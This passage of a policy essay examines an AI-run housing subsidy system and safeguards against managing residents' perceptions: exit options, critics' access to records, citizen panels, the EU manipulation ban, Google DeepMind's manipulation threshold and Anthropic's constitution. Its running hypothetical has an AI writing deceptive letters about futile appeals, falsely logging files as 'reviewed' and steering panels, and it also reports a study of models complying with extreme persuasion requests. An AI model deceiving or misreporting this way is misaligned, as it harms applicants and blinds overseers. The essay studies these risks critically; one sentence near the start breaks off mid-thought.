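The repair is the part institutions can most easily leave out. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, as if each person's income were the same every fortnight. In 2017, a member of the national appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that such averages could not establish a debt. Each ruling was binding only in its own case. The government did not challenge the rulings in court, the tribunal did not publish them, and the scheme continued against other people until late 2019. The housing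 city would need a further rule, such as requiring the engineers to review all similar decisions when several are reversed on the same ground.

A real option to leave makes acceptance more informative. Suppose any applicant could move their case from the AI to a panel of case officers, without penalty and with the same chance of a subsidy. If most applicants stayed with the AI, that would be better evidence than survey answers, so the option weakens the fifth premise.

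It is easy to undermine the option without abolishing it. If the panel takes nine months and the AI takes a day, people with rent to pay will choose the AI. A form with the AI already selected would inflate the number who stay, much as ticked boxes did on the cookie notices. The economist Albert Hirschman described a subtler problem in 1970. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an institution loses its most effective critics. In the housing city, confident applicants might move to the panel while people who struggle with forms stay with the AI. Residents who have never applied can't use the option at all, although they supply most of the answers in the survey.

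### Critics who can see the records

A tenants' association with access to the anonymized records could find out in an afternoon that every southern appeal had failed. Organized opposition weakens the fifth premise by giving someone the means and a motive to expose perception management. It also weakens the third premise, because a greater chance of exposure raises the expected penalty for misleading people. The investigation of the fake comments on net neutrality shows why access matters. Anyone could read the comments, but only an attorney general with legal powers was able to trace the companies that produced them.

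Critics have interests of their own. An association might publicize one shocking refusal and ignore a thousand fair ones, and its members may care more about existing tenants than about people still waiting for a home. This matters less if the system's defenders can use the same data to reply. A greater danger is that critics come to depend on the city for money, or that officials cite privacy as a reason to release only summaries. The records may also be wrong. If the AI writes the case notes, it may enter "reviewed" for files that nobody opened, so critics need to be able to contact a sample of the applicants.

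### Taking part, or appearing to

The safeguards so far try to stop the score from rising for bad reasons, whereas public participation could supply some of the missing legitimacy. According to democratic theories, residents who help write the system's rules have a share in its authority that no letter could give them. Gilad Abiri, whose later work proposes regulating AI for perceived legitimacy, made a similar case in *Public Constitutional AI* about the written principles that companies use to train their models. Belshaw quotes Abiri's argument that private efforts improve transparency but fail to create "genuine democratic legitimacy", because an AI system built on abstract models lacks the social context that gives human judgement its authority. Abiri therefore wants the public to help write the principles.

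In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a small experimental model on the result. The experiment showed that public input can change how a company trains a model. But Anthropic had chosen the method, filtered the proposals and rewritten them for training, and nothing obliged it to use the rules in its products.

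Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described how participation can be just for show. Her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks participation on eight rungs. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or soothe people instead of letting them decide. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give them real influence. In one of Arnstein's examples of manipulation, officials set up advisory committees of citizens for the purpose of "engineering their support".

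People can tell real influence from a sham voice only when the public and the authority disagree. Suppose a panel of residents, drawn by lot, decides how the housing system should weigh a family with a newborn against a disabled man living alone. The residents have influence if the council must adopt their rule or reject it in a public vote, even when officials dislike the result. If the council only thanks them, their voice is a sham, but the research on students' work goals suggests that many would still feel better for having spoken. Participation can therefore become another way to raise the perceived legitimacy score. An AI that prepares the panel's reading and summarizes its discussions could also steer the panel towards the rule the system already follows, so the city would need people with no stake in the system to do that work.

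### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 kept that ban. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing that already applied and extended the list of banned practices from eight to ten.

The ban applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

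A southern applicant might have a case if she relied on a useless appeal instead of looking for help elsewhere, and then lost her home, because the deceptive letter would have led her to make a harmful decision. Lawyers could still argue over whether letters that emerged from retraining were "purposefully" deceptive. The residents in the survey have a much weaker case, because forming a false opinion and giving it to a pollster is hardly a harmful decision for any of them. The ban protects individuals from harm, so it could miss a deception that slightly impairs the judgement of a whole city's residents.

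The ban works against the third premise by making perception management more expensive. But somebody has to detect the deception first, and each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so the city might pay nothing.

Other parts of the Act would help more with detection. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. The amending law postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, so until then the city would have to rely mostly on other laws and its own judgment.

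### A company threshold for manipulation

AI companies can undermine the fourth premise by limiting what their models are able or willing to do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further precautions. Version 3.1, published in April, includes a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company must then show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public.

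Google DeepMind (2026) also described its tests for this, which randomly assign people to information without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. The tests measure how much the model changes people's attitudes and behaviour and how often it tries to manipulate them. The third group is useful because nobody in the housing city gave an explicit order to manipulate people. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the company's new model against the threshold.

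The housing system would probably still fall outside it. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and places it among the risks of misuse, where someone uses a model to do harm. The city meant no harm, and misleading letters in one city are not a severe risk by the framework's standards. The company also assesses its models before release, whereas the southern version's behaviour came from the city's quarterly retraining. One reason the framework gives for not requiring stronger protection against theft of such models is that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation, but that defence is weakest when the people who have been misled are satisfied.

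*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes several changes but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability. There is some reason for this concern. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as support for terrorism or child abuse, but that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion. Gemini 4 has since replaced that model. Even a perfect refusal rate on such topics would be little evidence that a model would refuse to write the housing letters, because a request for a kind letter about an appeal looks entirely innocent.

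### Anthropic's tests of legitimate power

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company asks Claude to avoid helping people gain or use power illegitimately. It offers three questions for judging a case. The first is whether the power comes from a process widely recognized as fair, such as an election, or from fraud, coercion or deception. The second is whether courts, elections, a free press or other checks can still hold the power to account. The third is whether its holders act openly or depend on concealment. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

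The answers to these questions do not depend on how many people approve, so a high legitimacy score could not supply them. The southern appeals do badly on all three questions, even if the elected council lawfully set up the system. The letters deceive people, the appeals cannot correct a decision, and the arrangement depends on residents not knowing this. A model that applied the questions correctly would refuse to write the letters, or would say in them that nobody could change the decision.

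But the model needs the facts. If the city's software supplied only an applicant's name and a note that appeals were available, Claude could write the misleading letter in good faith. Retraining on the score could also erode the principles, as happened to the chatbot's safety training in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Anthropic itself warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

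Critics have asked what gives a company the right to write such a document. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that Anthropic's language overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down who has the power to shape the model. Their argument is a version of the first premise, since the word "constitution" may make the company's authority look more justified without changing who holds it. Publishing the principles is still useful, because outsiders can compare them with what the model does.

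The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, makes a more practical objection in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It argues that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but gives users no way to object if Claude fails to protect them. An applicant in the south who received a misleading letter from Claude could not take her case to Anthropic under the constitution. She would need to appeal to someone in her own city with the power to decide her case.
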